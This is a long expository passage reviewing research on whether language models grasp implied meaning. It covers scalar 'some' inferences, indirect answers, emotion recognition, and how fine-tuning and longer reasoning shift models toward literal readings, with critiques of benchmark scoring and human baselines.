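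Writing and interpreting are different tasks, since a writer starts with a meaning and needs only one situation that fits it, while a listener has to rule out the other readings. But the hard items are weak evidence that GPT-4o writes well and reads badly. On those items, people agreed with GPT-4o's intended meaning only 27% of the time, so its writing had usually failed to convey that meaning too. Over-reading a detail could cause both problems, since a writer who thinks "sheepish" is enough to signal an apology will also read an apology into it.

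### Guessing how the speaker feels

*CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can name a speaker's emotion in 300 scenes involving sarcasm, mixed signals, strategic politeness, passive aggression or deflection. In one scene, a programmer's update has undone most of the day's work, and a teammate sighs and says "Well, that went... great." All three annotators judged the teammate to be sad. Models chose from eight emotions, so random guessing would score 12.5%. Llama-3.1-70B scored highest of the seven models, with 25%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini both scored 19%.

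Chun and colleagues compare the 25% with "54% human majority agreement", which is the share of scenes in which exactly two of the three annotators chose the same emotion, not a human score on the task. All three agreed on 14% of the scenes, and each chose a different emotion on 31%. A more comparable figure is 61%, the rate at which the average annotator matched the official answer.

Even that figure overstates how well people do, because the official answers came from the annotators' own labels. Across all the scenes, two annotators picked the same emotion in only 292 of 900 pairings, or 32%. A fourth person who didn't help set the answers would probably score well below 61%. The models may still be worse at this than people, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

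Formatting also affects the comparison between models. Chun and colleagues count a response as wrong if their program cannot extract an answer from it, which happened with 37% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses and 28% of GPT-5-mini's. If only readable responses are counted, Gemini's accuracy rises from 13% to about 21% and GPT-5-mini's from 19% to about 26%, which puts GPT-5-mini slightly ahead of Llama, whose responses were all readable.

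The models did worst on sarcasm, averaging 15%, even though people agreed with one another most about it. Chun and colleagues suggest that models cannot yet use the cues people rely on. CEI measures a skill that matters in conversation, but a low score is poor evidence that a model reads literally by default. A model that answers "anger" for the teammate's remark has detected the sarcasm and still gets no credit. The models also chose anger and sadness too often across the whole test, which we would not expect if they were taking cheerful words literally.

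Chun and colleagues report that in a 2023 comparison by Jennifer Hu, Sammy Floyd and others, models matched people on conventional implicatures but did worse than people on those that depend on context.

### Right answers without the conversation

A listener can arrive at the right meaning because it was already likely before the speaker said anything. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues checked how often models might be doing this. They used the 271 implicatures whose cancellation they had studied in people: 46 sentences with "some", 31 passages from newspaper articles, 144 short exchanges taken mostly from earlier tests, and 50 excerpts from real telephone conversations. In one phone excerpt, "We're close to the golf course" implies that the speaker's family plays golf near home, and the follow-up "Unfortunately the house is taking up time" undermines that belief.

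In the recognition task, the model reads the conversation and a statement of the implied belief, then labels the statement true or false. In the cancellation task, the model passes if the probability it gives to "true" falls after it reads the follow-up. To pass the belief update task, the model must first label the statement true and then give "true" a lower probability after the follow-up.

The researchers also ran the recognition task without the conversation, using only the statement and a reworded question about what the model already believed. The table gives the percentage recognition scores for people and three of the models.

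| | "Some" sentences | Newspaper passages | Short exchanges | Telephone excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 90 | 91 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 83 | 84 | 81 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, no conversation | 96 | 45 | 44 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 | 94 | 77 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no conversation | 100 | 71 | 88 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100 | 87 | 71 | 70 |
| Gemma 3 4B, no conversation | 100 | 77 | 100 | 92 |

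Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B both got every "some" item right without seeing what anyone had said. One of the statements is "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax", which is easy to guess because most things that are true of some places are not true of all. In Rational Speech Acts terms, the models could be answering from the prior alone, without considering why the speaker chose "some".

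The recognition task also favours models that tend to answer "true", because that is always the correct answer, and penalises those that tend to answer "false". The smallest Qwen 3 model scored zero on all four kinds of item, with and without the conversation. Gemma 3 4B did better on short exchanges and telephone excerpts when it was not shown the conversation. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues shuffled the order of the two options, which controls for a preference for the first option but not for the word "true". A set with equal numbers of true and false statements would help distinguish models that understand the speaker from models that simply tend to answer "true".

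By contrast, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, clearly used what people said. Reading the conversation raised its score from 44% to 81% on short exchanges and from 20% to 44% on telephone excerpts. Its score on the telephone excerpts may be low partly because it tends not to call an unstated belief true. That would still mean it failed to recover the meaning people did, but this is a less serious failure than missing the hint altogether.

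The text of the paper gives the best result on the telephone excerpts as 60%, from Llama 3.3 70B, but this counts only the largest and most recent model of each type. In the full results, the much smaller Qwen 3 4B scored 78%, the same as people. It scored 58% when it wasn't shown the conversation, so part of its 78%, too, may come from a tendency to agree.

Good listeners use prior expectations, so an answer that agrees with those expectations is not a mistake, but it gives no evidence that the listener took account of the speaker's words. Items where the words overturn an expectation are more informative, which is why the cancellation task is useful. People lowered their belief after the follow-up in 92% of the telephone excerpts, compared with 88% for a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and only 38% for GPT-5.4.

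That last figure probably exaggerates GPT-5.4's difficulty. For models with public weights, the researchers read exact probabilities, so even a tiny drop counts. For GPT-5.4, they sampled ten answers and used the proportion that were "true". If all ten were already "false" before the follow-up, the proportion could not fall, and if all ten were "true", a slight loss of confidence might not show. The belief update scores avoid the first problem by requiring the model to accept the belief to begin with, but they are low for both people and models. On telephone excerpts, people scored 72%, against 40% for the best of the large models that the researchers highlight.

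The human task was also different, because people rated how likely a belief was instead of choosing "true" or "false". The researchers counted a belief as recognised if its adjusted rating was above average. Half of the items each person saw included a cancelling remark, which would have lowered that average. A human score of 100% on "some" therefore means that people rated "not all" as relatively likely every time, not that they would always have answered "true".

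### Measuring probabilities or asking for an answer

How researchers question a model can change how capable it appears. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) compared two methods using 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words, such as "good" and "excellent", each in 100 different sentences.

The direct method compares the probabilities the model assigns to two continuations. After "The movie is good", the model passes if it assigns a higher probability to "The movie is not excellent" than to "The movie is excellent". With prompting, the model answers whether it can conclude one sentence from the other, or chooses which of two numbered sentences follows. Cho used three wordings for each kind of prompt and tested three sizes each of Flan-T5 and Qwen2, the largest with 7 billion parameters. These are small, old models by 2026 standards, so the study is better evidence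 about the methods than about what AI can now do.

The two methods often gave different answers for the same model. Correlations between them were mostly between 0.10 and 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and some were negative. Cho's abstract says that neither method consistently gave better results, but the results section shows lower direct scores in nearly every condition, with a few exceptions among the smaller Flan-T5 models.

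Cho does not decide whether a model's probabilities or its prompted answers better reflect what it knows, and there are reasons to distrust both measures. The direct method works against the pragmatic reading because "The movie is not excellent" has an extra word, and longer continuations tend to be less probable whatever they mean. In the numbered prompts that Cho prints, the pragmatic reading is always option 1, so a model that tends to answer "1" would appear to understand what speakers mean even if it did not.

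Some of the Qwen2 results fit that description. When choosing between numbered sentences, these models often scored close to 100% and treated all word pairs alike. People draw the inference far more readily from "sometimes" than from "ugly". Cho's scoring counts the inference as correct for every pair, so a model that always draws it gets a perfect score even though people don't always draw it. When prompted, the larger Flan-T5 models varied from pair to pair, which is closer to the human pattern even where their accuracy was lower.

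### Why the human average is not a ceiling

The human average on LUDWIG is the mean of twenty people, some more careful than others, and the best of them got 92%, so the average is not the best possible score. Ruis and colleagues found that some human errors came from items with more than one reasonable interpretation and others from mistakes in the official labels, which cost a point even to someone who understood the speaker perfectly.

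A model can therefore score above 86.2% without understanding implicature better than people do. It may be more consistent than someone working through 150 items in a row. A model trained on similar data could also learn which reading the labellers prefer when two are possible. Ruis and colleagues did not expect any model to beat the best human score, given the nature of the task. A rise from 80% to 90% on LUDWIG probably reflects real improvement, but a rise from 92% to 96% could come largely from learning the labellers' preferences.

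Removing the ambiguous examples would raise the highest achievable score, but the results could then overstate models' ability. An earlier implicature task in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, excludes examples that its creators found ambiguous, and Ruis and colleagues expect it to overestimate how well models handle implicatures in natural conversation. They kept such examples in their own test because people often understand ambiguous remarks without trouble, and they wanted to know whether models can too.

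### What misreading costs users

In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) criticises pragmatics tests for relying on multiple choice and on isolated, artificial sentences. He notes that a model may pick the right option and still fail to respond appropriately in its own words. He also objects that researchers use people mainly as a baseline for scoring models, although people write and interpret language differently when they talk to a machine.

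Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, asked users to judge models' replies. They wrote 30 typical chatbot messages, each with the underlying purpose of getting information, getting guidance or expressing a feeling. "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" is a statement, but the writer presumably wants help. A reply to "I feel so relieved today" should acknowledge the feeling before offering any facts or advice.

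In the first experiment, 51 people sorted the messages by purpose. GPT-4o agreed with their most common choice on 26 of the 30 messages. GPT-3.5 agreed on 10, which is no better than guessing among three options. For a typical message, about 72% of the people made the most common choice.

In the second experiment, five models answered each message twice, once with only general instructions and once with a short description of the message's purpose added. A new group of 84 people rated individual replies for relevance and quality on five-point scales, without seeing the two versions side by side. Replies written with the description got higher ratings. The estimated gains were 0.25 points in relevance and 0.40 in quality for requests for guidance, and 0.36 and 0.33 for expressions of feeling. The gains for requests for information were smaller and could have been due to chance. The analysis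 did not establish that the benefit differed between purposes or that weaker models benefited more.

In a third experiment, 29 people saw pairs of replies side by side and chose the one written with the description 67.6% of the time. Hota and Jokinen drew the ten pairs from cases in which ratings in the second experiment had differed by more than two points. This made a clear preference likely, so the result does not estimate how often users in general would prefer such replies.

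These experiments measure the benefit of telling a model what the user wants, which is not quite the same as the harm done when a model misreads the user. Hota and Jokinen did not check whether the ordinary replies had misread the message. They also did not test an equally long description that left out the user's purpose, so some of the gain may have come from the extra guidance. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and three small open ones, and newer models may need the hint less. For everyday messages like these, the average benefit was a few tenths of a point on a five-point scale, but an occasional reply could still have badly misjudged what the user needed.

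## Why do models settle on the literal reading?

When asked "Have you seen my phone?", OpenAI's GPT-3 replied "Yes, I have seen your phone." A person would probably have said where it was. Ruis and colleagues begin their paper with this exchange, which has several possible explanations. Ordinary text may not teach models how to infer what a speaker means. Models may not take into account what the speaker could have said instead. Training after pretraining may also push models towards literal answers, perhaps because developers want it to. The evidence is strongest that this later training affects how models interpret the word "some", but the same training often makes them better at understanding indirect answers.

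### What text leaves out

People seldom write down how they worked out what a remark meant. In a detective story, one character might say "I wore gloves" and another might stop looking for prints, without the author explaining that gloves cover fingertips. The text a model learns to predict therefore contains many remarks and reactions but few of the inferences that connect them. This matters if interpretation requires reasoning rather than looking up stored meanings, the view that Park and colleagues take from cognitive science.

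If models mostly learn stored meanings, they should do better on implicatures that recur in the same form than on those that depend on the situation. Ruis and colleagues checked this by sorting some test items by hand. They found 47 generalized implicatures, such as "Some" in reply to "You know all these people?", and 94 context-dependent ones, such as "I've gotta get up early" in reply to "Want to stay for a nightcap?" Models often did significantly worse on the context-dependent items. But people found those items harder too, so the difference does not show that models lack something people have.

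One test item shows more directly how a missing step can matter. Someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and hears "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is one. GPT-4 got this wrong with all six wordings of the prompt. When the prompt included examples with their reasoning written out, GPT-4 wrote that there must be a bus but that it might not be dependable, and answered correctly with five of the six wordings. It evidently had the knowledge it needed but had failed to use it without the examples.

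However, pretraining teaches more than the early results suggested. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) repeated the yes-or-no test on newer base models, which have only been through pretraining. GPT-3's base model had scored 57.7% without solved examples. OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, scored 71.7% with 7 billion parameters and 75.5% with 32 billion. The test items have been public since 2020, so some of this gain could come from the newer models having seen them in training.

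The amount of training text also seems to matter. On AltPrag, the test in which a model explains why a speaker might choose one reply over another, Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter base model scored 6.48 out of 10, while OLMo-2 7B, which is four times as large, scored 6.13. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens and OLMo-2 7B on 4 trillion. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, but ordinary text clearly teaches a fair amount about implied meaning even though it leaves out most of the reasoning.

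### Do models think of the alternatives?

Hu and colleagues divide a scalar inference into two steps, finding the alternatives and ruling them out. A listener who never thinks of "all" has no reason to infer "not all" from "some". Some developmental psychologists think this is why young children often accept "some" where an adult would insist on "all".

Barner, Brooks and Bale (2011), in *Accessing the unsaid*, showed four-year-olds pictures in which all three objects fitted a description, such as three animals reading. The children tended to accept "only some" statements about these pictures, even though they were false. They did much better with "Only the cat and the dog are reading", which names the animals and so makes it easy to think of the third. "Only" makes the exclusion part of the literal meaning, so a child can't accept the sentence just by ignoring an implicature. An MIT OpenCourseWare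 lecture concludes that the children had no separate difficulty ruling out alternatives once they had them in mind.

Other researchers explain the children's answers differently. *Some Pieces Are Missing* describes an account by Napoleon Katsos and Dorothy Bishop, in which children notice that "some" is under-informative but tolerate it more than adults do. Dimitrios Skordos and Anna Papafragou argue that children consider "all" when the context makes it relevant. *Salient alternatives facilitate implicatures* summarises their experiment, in which children were more likely to reject an under-informative "some" if they had already heard sentences with "all". Adults showed no such effect. *Complex Inferential Processes Are Needed for Implicature Comprehension* cites later evidence against the idea that children's main problem is retrieving the stronger word.

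Language models can easily produce the stronger word when a sentence calls for it. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, sentences such as "The elephant is big, but not" and recorded which words it predicted next. Its top prediction for this sentence was "huge", and it gave "impossible" a high probability after "hard, but not". In the telephone sentences Degen studied, BERT, an older model, gave "all" a higher probability where people drew the inference more readily. The correlation was only moderate (0.40), but it means that even these old models had learned something about when "all" is a natural alternative.

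But the words "but not" signal a contrast, much as naming the cat and the dog points to the third animal. The experiment shows that GPT-2 had learned which words contrast with "big". Hu and colleagues did not test whether GPT-2 would use those words when reading "The elephant is big" by itself.

In Cho's experiments, nearly all the models chose the pragmatic reading more often when they saw "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" side by side than when they judged one sentence at a time. The setup resembles the children's tests, but the difference can't come from supplying a missing word, because "excellent" appears in both versions of the task. The side-by-side version also offers no literal answer, because neither sentence follows logically from "The movie is good".

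The same point counts against missing alternatives as an explanation for other failures. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tell a model that a speaker said "Some boys play" and ask whether the speaker believes "Not all boys play". The question already contains the word "all", so a model that answers "no" doesn't need to retrieve it, though it may still fail to treat "All boys play" as something the speaker could have said. For "I wore gloves", there is no standard stronger word to retrieve.

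### What later training changes

In 2022, Ruis and colleagues compared base models with three kinds of fine-tuned model. The first kind was fine-tuned on dialogue, and the one example they tested, BlenderBot, scored 53.4%, barely above chance. The second kind was fine-tuned on many tasks with a single written instruction for each dataset. Flan-T5, the better of the two models in this group, scored 60.8%. The third kind was fine-tuned with a separate instruction for every example and did much better.

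The developers of the most successful models had not published their training methods, so the comparison could not isolate the cause. The closest thing to a controlled test was a pair of Cohere models that, according to Ruis and colleagues, differed only in this last kind of fine-tuning. Without solved examples in the prompt, the base model scored 58.5% and the fine-tuned one 60.2%. With one example, they scored 63.0% and 72.8%.

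One example is unlikely to teach a model about implicature. Ruis and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random answers attached to the examples. The fine-tuned model did no worse, so the examples had mainly shown it what form the answer should take. A low score without examples can reflect confusion about the task rather than a literal reading.

Yu and colleagues could follow training more closely because they used open models whose developers release a copy, or checkpoint, after each stage. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored each model's AltPrag explanations against reference explanations and compared explanations from different stages head-to-head. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored about 6 out of 10, and models generally scored 8 or more after preference tuning. In the head-to-head comparisons, OLMo-2 7B beat its base version 73.1% of the time after supervised fine-tuning,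 and the preference-tuned version beat the fine-tuned one 80.2% of the time.

The improvement was slightly less regular than Yu and colleagues describe. For the largest OLMo-2 model, the base version beat the supervised version in 56.7% of comparisons, although the preference-tuned version easily beat both. Preference tuning also teaches models to write answers that judges like, so some of the gain may come from how well the models explain themselves. GPT-4.1's scores correlated less with trained annotators' scores for the preference-tuned models (0.65) than for models from the earlier stages (about 0.85).

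Kou and colleagues got very different results when they asked about "some". They gave the checkpoints the same four solved examples each time, allowed no written reasoning, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The table shows how often each checkpoint chose the pragmatic reading of "some" and of word pairs such as "good" and "excellent", along with its accuracy on the indirect answers that Ruis and colleagues used.

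| Model and stage | "Some" (%) | Word pairs (%) | Indirect answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, base | 75.6 | 39.5 | 67.0 |
| OLMo-3, fine-tuned on thinking traces | 39.7 | 5.3 | 76.8 |
| OLMo-3, then preference tuning | 53.8 | 4.6 | 75.1 |
| OLMo-3, then reinforcement learning | 32.1 | 4.4 | 74.7 |
| Tülu-3, supervised fine-tuning | 46.2 | 10.2 | 76.5 |
| Tülu-3, then preference tuning | 14.1 | 4.0 | 73.7 |
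| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 41.0 | 32.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 85.9 | 46.8 | 73.7 |

The OLMo-3 base model usually took "some" to mean "not all", and it began defaulting to the literal reading when its developers fine-tuned it on reasoning traces. This is evidence against the idea that the model never learned the inference from text. In Tülu-3, which Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest drop in "not all" readings came with preference tuning.

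No single kind of training produced the change every time. The distilled Qwen model had also trained on reasoning traces, written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, but it read "some" far more pragmatically than its base model. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, applied directly to OLMo-3's base model, left the figure at 78.2%. When the rewards came from a mixture of tasks, it rose to 94.9%.

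These results and those of Yu and colleagues can both be right. In the Tülu-3 model with 8 billion parameters, which both studies tested, preference tuning won 68.0% of the AltPrag comparisons while the pragmatic reading of "some" fell by 32 points. In AltPrag, the model is told that there is an intention to explain, whereas in the question about "some" it has to infer whether the speaker meant more than the literal meaning. A model could get better at describing intentions when asked and still become less likely to infer them unprompted.

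The type of inference matters as well. The same fine-tuning step on thinking traces that made OLMo-3 read "some" literally also raised its accuracy on indirect answers by almost 10 points. Kou and colleagues suspect that reasoning models learn to check what strictly follows from a sentence. This habit would work against inferring "not all" from "some", which isn't a strict entailment. It would do less harm with "I wore gloves", where the listener has to connect the reply to the question through a fact about the world. The distilled Qwen model doesn't fit this account well, since it learned from the same sort of traces and moved the other way.

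A change in how readily a model says "yes" could also explain part of the pattern. In the question format that Kou and colleagues mainly use, "yes" is the pragmatic answer to every question about "some", whereas the correct reading of an indirect answer may be "yes" or "no". The distilled Qwen model's scores on "some", "or" and the word pairs all rose together, as they would if it had just become more likely to say "yes". When Kou and colleagues varied how long other models thought, they found that a drift towards "yes" explained much of the apparent gain in some of them.

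The core test is also small, with only 26 to 33 items for each logical word, so one item can move a score by three or four points. The small sample size is not enough to explain OLMo-3's 36-point drop, but the partial recovery after preference tuning could come from a handful of items.

Kou and colleagues also describe the checkpoint comparisons as correlational. Each stage changes the training data, the training method and the style of the answers at once, and later checkpoints have had more training overall. To find out which of these makes a model literal, researchers would have to train copies of one model that differ in only one respect.

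Kou and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Cho shifted a model's readings of scalar words by adjusting its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This method can show that a reading depends on an internal state that researchers can change without retraining, but it would not show which stage of training produced that state.

### Do developers want literal answers?

Developers often want a model to do exactly what they ask. OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1 says the model follows instructions more literally than its predecessors, which inferred users' intentions more freely. Literal reading makes a model more predictable, but users have to spell out more of what they want.

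Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want its argument changed. Developers have reason to worry about both errors, since models in the DRInQ tests sometimes read insults into offers of help.

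These documents state what the companies want, and a model may not do it. They also concern requests made to the model, whereas the tests are mostly about what one person meant by a remark to another. If training for literal compliance had made models literal in general, we would also expect them to get worse at interpreting indirect answers. But in the checkpoint results, accuracy on indirect answers rose or stayed roughly level as the reading of "some" became more literal. Those checkpoints come from open research models, though, and the companies' own models could have changed differently during training.

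### Is the literal reading of "some" a mistake?

"Some boys play" is true if all of them do, so a model that does not infer "not all" has not misunderstood the words. Kou and colleagues accept both readings as valid, so they report which one a model chose instead of marking one as correct. On this view, a fall from 75.6% to 39.7% is a change of preference, and a cautious listener might prefer the second model.

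One reply is that the question was about the speaker's beliefs, and a speaker who knew that all the boys were playing would normally have said so. If an assistant is told that "some of the tests failed" and thinks it quite possible that all of them did, it may look for the wrong fault. But a cautious listener should consider what the speaker knows, as people did in Goodman and Stuhlmüller's experiment with the letters.

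Kou and colleagues tested this with scenarios in which the speaker either had or had not checked everything. Annotators reviewed 24 of them and judged "some" misleading in every scenario where the speaker had checked everything, and fine in every scenario where the speaker had not. Most models made little use of this difference. Qwen3 32B's rate of pragmatic readings differed by only 4.2 percentage points between the two kinds of scenario. A model that reads "some" literally whatever the speaker knows is ignoring the information a cautious listener would use, so caution does not explain its reading.

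Models might also detect that "some" is odd but accept the sentence anyway, as Katsos and Bishop found with children. Children who accept an under-informative sentence as true often give it the middle mark on a three-point scale. Kou and colleagues asked Qwen3 models to rate sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals" as completely right, a bit wrong or completely wrong. Without a reasoning trace, the versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters rated at least 95% of these sentences completely right. In studies of adults that Kou and colleagues cite, 54% to 100% of participants rejected such sentences.

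Other models can take into account what the speaker knows. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, set to think only briefly, showed an 84-point gap between the informed and the uninformed speaker.

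## Does thinking longer make a model read less literally?

That 84-point gap shrank to 62.5 points when Kou and colleagues set gpt-oss-120b to think for longer. More time might have been expected to widen the gap, since it gives a listener more chance to consider what the speaker knew. Longer thinking also made most of the open models they tested read "some" or "or" more literally, but several of these models got better at understanding metaphors and indirect answers.

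### Two accounts of human listeners

When Tarzan asks Jane "Do you like my friends?" and she answers "Some of them", he will probably conclude that she doesn't like them all. *Some utterances are underinformative* (Bott and Noveck, 2004) uses this example to compare two accounts of how he reaches that conclusion. According to relevance theory, he has to process Jane's answer more deeply in its context, which takes effort. The linguist Stephen Levinson argues that the word "some" triggers the conclusion automatically, and that the listener can cancel it afterwards. Green's review of Levinson's 2000 book quotes his description of suggestions that an expression "generally or normally carries, by default".

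Bott and Noveck tested the two accounts by timing how long people took to judge sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals", which is false only if "some" means "some but not all". *Some inferences still take time* (Huang and Snedeker, 2018) explains that people who judged the sentence false took longer than those who judged it true. *Scalar implicatures* (Marty and Chemla, 2013) reports that the delay remained when the experimenters told people which meaning to use, and that people gave more literal answers when they had less time. If people inferred "not all" first and then had to cancel it to read the sentence literally, the literal answer should have been slower.

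Other researchers dispute this interpretation. "Some but not all" is a stronger claim than "some", so people may simply need longer to process it, whichever meaning occurs to them first. Kou and colleagues cite other experiments in which people drew the inference without delay when the alternatives were prominent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* entry also points out that listeners who draw an implicature and then cancel it are hard to distinguish from those who never draw it.

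The effort account predicts that a language model will produce more "not all" readings when it thinks longer. The default account predicts fewer, if the model uses the extra thinking to check what the words strictly mean. The model's understanding of indirect answers should stay the same or improve, because a listener can only infer their meaning. Kou and colleagues also considered a third possibility, based on children's development, in which thinking strengthens a model's existing tendency. Small models would then become more literal and large ones more pragmatic. These predictions rest on analogies with people, since nobody has shown that writing a longer trace resembles a person's mental effort.

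### Changing only the amount of thinking

Kou and colleagues varied only how much each model thought, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns thinking off. With thinking on, the researchers either stopped the model after a set number of tokens or let it finish, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens. To turn thinking off in most open models without a switch, they inserted an empty reasoning trace. For gpt-oss and the closed models, they compared the lowest available thinking setting with the highest.

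The researchers tested 40 open models and seven closed ones. The main questions were the "Some boys play" questions described earlier and similar ones about whether "or" means "not both". With more thinking, 30 of the 40 open models became significantly more literal about at least one of the two words and passed checks the researchers had chosen beforehand. Four models moved the other way, five showed no clear change, and one became more literal only when it had to answer "yes" or "no".

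The table shows the change in percentage points from the least thinking to the most. Positive numbers mean more pragmatic readings or, for indirect answers, higher accuracy.

| Model | "Some" | "Or" | Word pairs | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +5.5 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +7.5 | +6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | +20.8 | +2.5 |
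| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | +41.7 | +10.0 |

The drops in the first three rows are large compared with the uncertainty, even though the core test is small. When Kou and colleagues repeated the test with 300 items per word, Qwen3-8B's pragmatic readings fell by 37.7 points for both "some" and "or". Not all newer models behave like GPT-5. GPT-5.4 became 20 points more literal about "or" but showed no clear change on "some".

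The gains on indirect answers in the first four rows could all be due to chance. Other tests give better evidence that thinking helps when the meaning depends on context. In an exchange from one of these, Circa, someone asks "Do you want a new challenge?" and a friend who is thinking of changing jobs replies that work has been boring. Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on Circa, from 78.5% to 89.3% on metaphors, and from 49.5% to 71.8% on presuppositions. Of the 14 models tested on Circa and on a second set of presuppositions, none did significantly worse on either with thinking.

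For "some", the effect also depended on how long the model thought. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 128 tokens, it chose "not all" 66.7% of the time, 37.2 points more than with thinking off. The gain was only 5.1 points after 512 tokens, and after 1,024 the model chose "not all" 21.8 points less often than with thinking off. A little thinking therefore had the effect the effort account predicts, but further thinking reversed it. The instruction that stopped the model mentioned limited time, which could have encouraged a quick answer, but the loss at 1,024 tokens was similar without those words.

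### Where the reading changes

To see when a model's answer changes, Kou and colleagues cut its finished traces at a series of points between 0 and 2,048 tokens. At each cut they closed the trace and made the model answer from what it had written so far. With an empty trace, Qwen3-8B took "some" to mean "not all" 35.8% of the time. This rate rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens and fell to 1.1% by the end. The rate for "or" also rose at first and then fell.

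In 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces for "some", the model gave the pragmatic answer at one or more early cuts but the literal answer after the full trace. This figure is somewhat inflated, because each trace had up to eight chances to produce a pragmatic answer. The average across traces at each cut is stronger evidence, since about half the answers were pragmatic at the 128-token cut alone.

Kou and colleagues call the pattern "entertain, then cancel" and conclude that their results fit the default account better than the idea that thinking steadily adds implicatures. This is more convincing for Qwen3-32B than for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B mostly read "some" literally before thinking, so "not all" was hardly its default, and the early rise in its "not all" readings fits the effort account better. Qwen3-32B is closer to Levinson's description, because it chose "not all" in about two-thirds of items without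 thinking, and that share fell with thinking without rising first.

One printed trace shows an example of this wavering. Asked whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts, the model writes that all elephants are mammals and that the sentence is "not the most comprehensive". It then reasons that the question asks for a good description, not the best one, and leans towards "yes". The researchers cut the trace just after it begins to reconsider, and the model answers "yes". The trace contains both the alternative "all" and the point that "some" is less informative, but the model doesn't treat this as a reason to reject the sentence, so writing down an alternative is not enough to produce the implicature.

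The answer a model gives after its trace is cut may also not be the one it would have given at that point without the interruption. A trace cut mid-thought is unusual text, and the model may be responding to that. In Phi-4-reasoning and two Qwen3.5 models, readings of words like "good" as "not excellent" jumped to around 40% after the first few dozen tokens, but the probabilities at the answer position still favoured the literal reading. For Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers also had to discard 1,163 of 1,800 traces for "some" because at least one cut produced an invalid answer. Qwen3-8B showed no such jump on word pairs, so its path is more trustworthy.

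The researchers had expected words such as "technically" to signal the change to a literal reading. These words preceded the change in only 20.6% of the Qwen3-8B traces that changed, and appeared in 39.1% of the traces that didn't change. The cuts show roughly when the answer changes, but not what changes it.

### Is it the reading or the answer format?

The pragmatic answer in the main test is "yes", so a model that became more likely to answer "no" to any question would appear to read more literally. Kou and colleagues checked for this by rewording the question so that the pragmatic answer was "no". They asked, in effect, whether the speaker had left it open that all the boys were playing. With this wording, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's pragmatic answers by 22.7 points, from almost zero. Part of the fall in its pragmatic answers on the main test may therefore have come from a greater tendency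 to answer "no".

They also tried a three-option format, in which the model decides whether "Not all boys play" must be true, may be true or must be false, given that some boys play. The literal answer is that it may be true, so a general preference for "yes" or "no" can't produce it. Thinking still made Qwen3-8B more literal, by 34.0 points for "some" and 13.8 for "or". Of the 24 models tested this way, 21 became more literal about at least one of the words. However, this question is about what follows from a sentence rather than what a speaker believes. The literal answer is correct in strict logic, so a model that thinks longer may just be answering a logic question better.

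Neither format is conclusive alone, but together they make it unlikely that a preference for "no" explains the whole effect. The evidence for GPT-5 is clearer. When the researchers removed the speaker's sentence, GPT-5 said "yes" more often with more thinking. That should have made it look more pragmatic in the main test, but it became more literal there.

Thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's pragmatic readings in the yes-or-no test but lowered them in the three-option one, and much of the rise came from a greater tendency to say "yes". Thinking moved Claude Opus 4.8 slightly towards the pragmatic reading even when the pragmatic answer was "no", but hardly changed its three-option result. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4 only with yes-or-no questions, so its gains may be real or may come from a similar drift towards "yes".

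The change can also be small because a model already reads mostly literally without thinking. Qwen3 models nearly always accepted "Some elephants are mammals" even without thinking, so testing them on this sentence, which was used in the human timing experiments, could show little about whether thinking makes models more literal. As later training made OLMo-3's default reading more literal, thinking reduced its pragmatic readings by less.

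Kou and colleagues had written down their predictions before the main experiments, and several failed:

- Pragmatic readings of "some" and "or" did not rise with thinking overall, as the effort account predicted.
- Larger models did not consistently become more pragmatic, as the developmental account predicted.
- The default account met only part of its test. Qwen3-14B became more literal about "some" and "or", but its combined score, which also included words such as "might", barely moved.
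- Placing 2,048 words of unrelated text before the question did not act like a load on human memory. It made Qwen3-8B more literal and Qwen3-14B less so.

Cancelling "not all" would be sensible if a model did it mainly when the speaker might not know all the facts. But most models made little use of what the speaker knew, which suggests that the extra thinking was mostly about what the words allow and little about the speaker.

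Thinking can still help a model withdraw an inference. On the test by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, when a follow-up remark cancelled a "not all" implicature, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 46.4% to 94.2%. But thinking also lowered the model's recognition of "not all" implicatures from 100% to 65.2%, though some of the perfect score without thinking may have come from a tendency to answer "true".

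### Attempts to keep the implied meaning

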